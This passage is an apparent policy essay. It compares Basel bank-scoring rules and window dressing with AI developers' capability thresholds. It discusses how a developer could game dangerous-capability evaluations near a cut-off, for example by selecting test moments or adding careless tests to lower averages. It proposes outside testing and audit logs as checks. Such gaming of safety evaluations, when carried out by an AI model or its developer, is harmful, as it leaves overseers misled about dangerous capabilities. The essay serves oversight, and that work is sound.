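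AI thresholds create the same problem near the cut-off. A developer gains most from a small change in an indicator when its model is just above a threshold, so outsiders should look hardest at results just below one. Anthropic's speed-up of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, is an example. That figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic distorted anything, just as a score of 229 doesn't show that a bank did. With banks, though, researchers can look at the figures for the months on either side of the reporting date. An AI developer could allow a similar check by keeping a record of every test run and every version tested, and showing it to an outside reviewer.

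Averaging would be a poor remedy for AI. A bank's average size over the year is a fair measure of the damage it could do, because it might fail on any day. A model that can design a weapon in one attempt out of ten is dangerous because of that one attempt, and averaging in the failures would hide that danger. A developer could also lower the average by adding careless tests. The useful part of the Basel reform for AI is that it stops banks from choosing which moment counts. An outside tester could similarly take that choice away from developers by deciding when to test a model and which version to use.

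The Committee's conditions for overruling the formula would be easier to adopt. A developer could state in advance what each test result would imply, publish the provisional verdict that follows from its results, and explain any departure from it. It could also require stronger evidence to move a model below a threshold than to move it above, as the Committee does when a home supervisor wants to lower its own bank's requirement. The developer could still use judgement about an unexpected ability, and readers would see where that judgement had changed the result.

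The measurements are much harder to copy. Banks report in euros under common definitions, auditors check their accounts, and the Committee reviews the quality of the data each summer before calculating the scores. AI developers often design, run and grade their own tests, and a score of 60% on one company's test can't be compared directly with 60% on another's. Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a common unit, but only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Committee has also kept the same cut-offs since it set them using end-2012 data, whereas AI tests can become saturated within months.

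Researchers could detect window dressing because dozens of banks report the same indicators every year, and some have more to gain from it than others. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and they often change their tests and thresholds. Even for banks, the studies show only how the indicators respond to the rules. Too few G-SIBs have failed to test whether the five equally weighted categories predict the damage a failure causes. The Committee's weights therefore remain a reasonable convention, like the equal weights Dawes recommended for outcomes nobody can measure.
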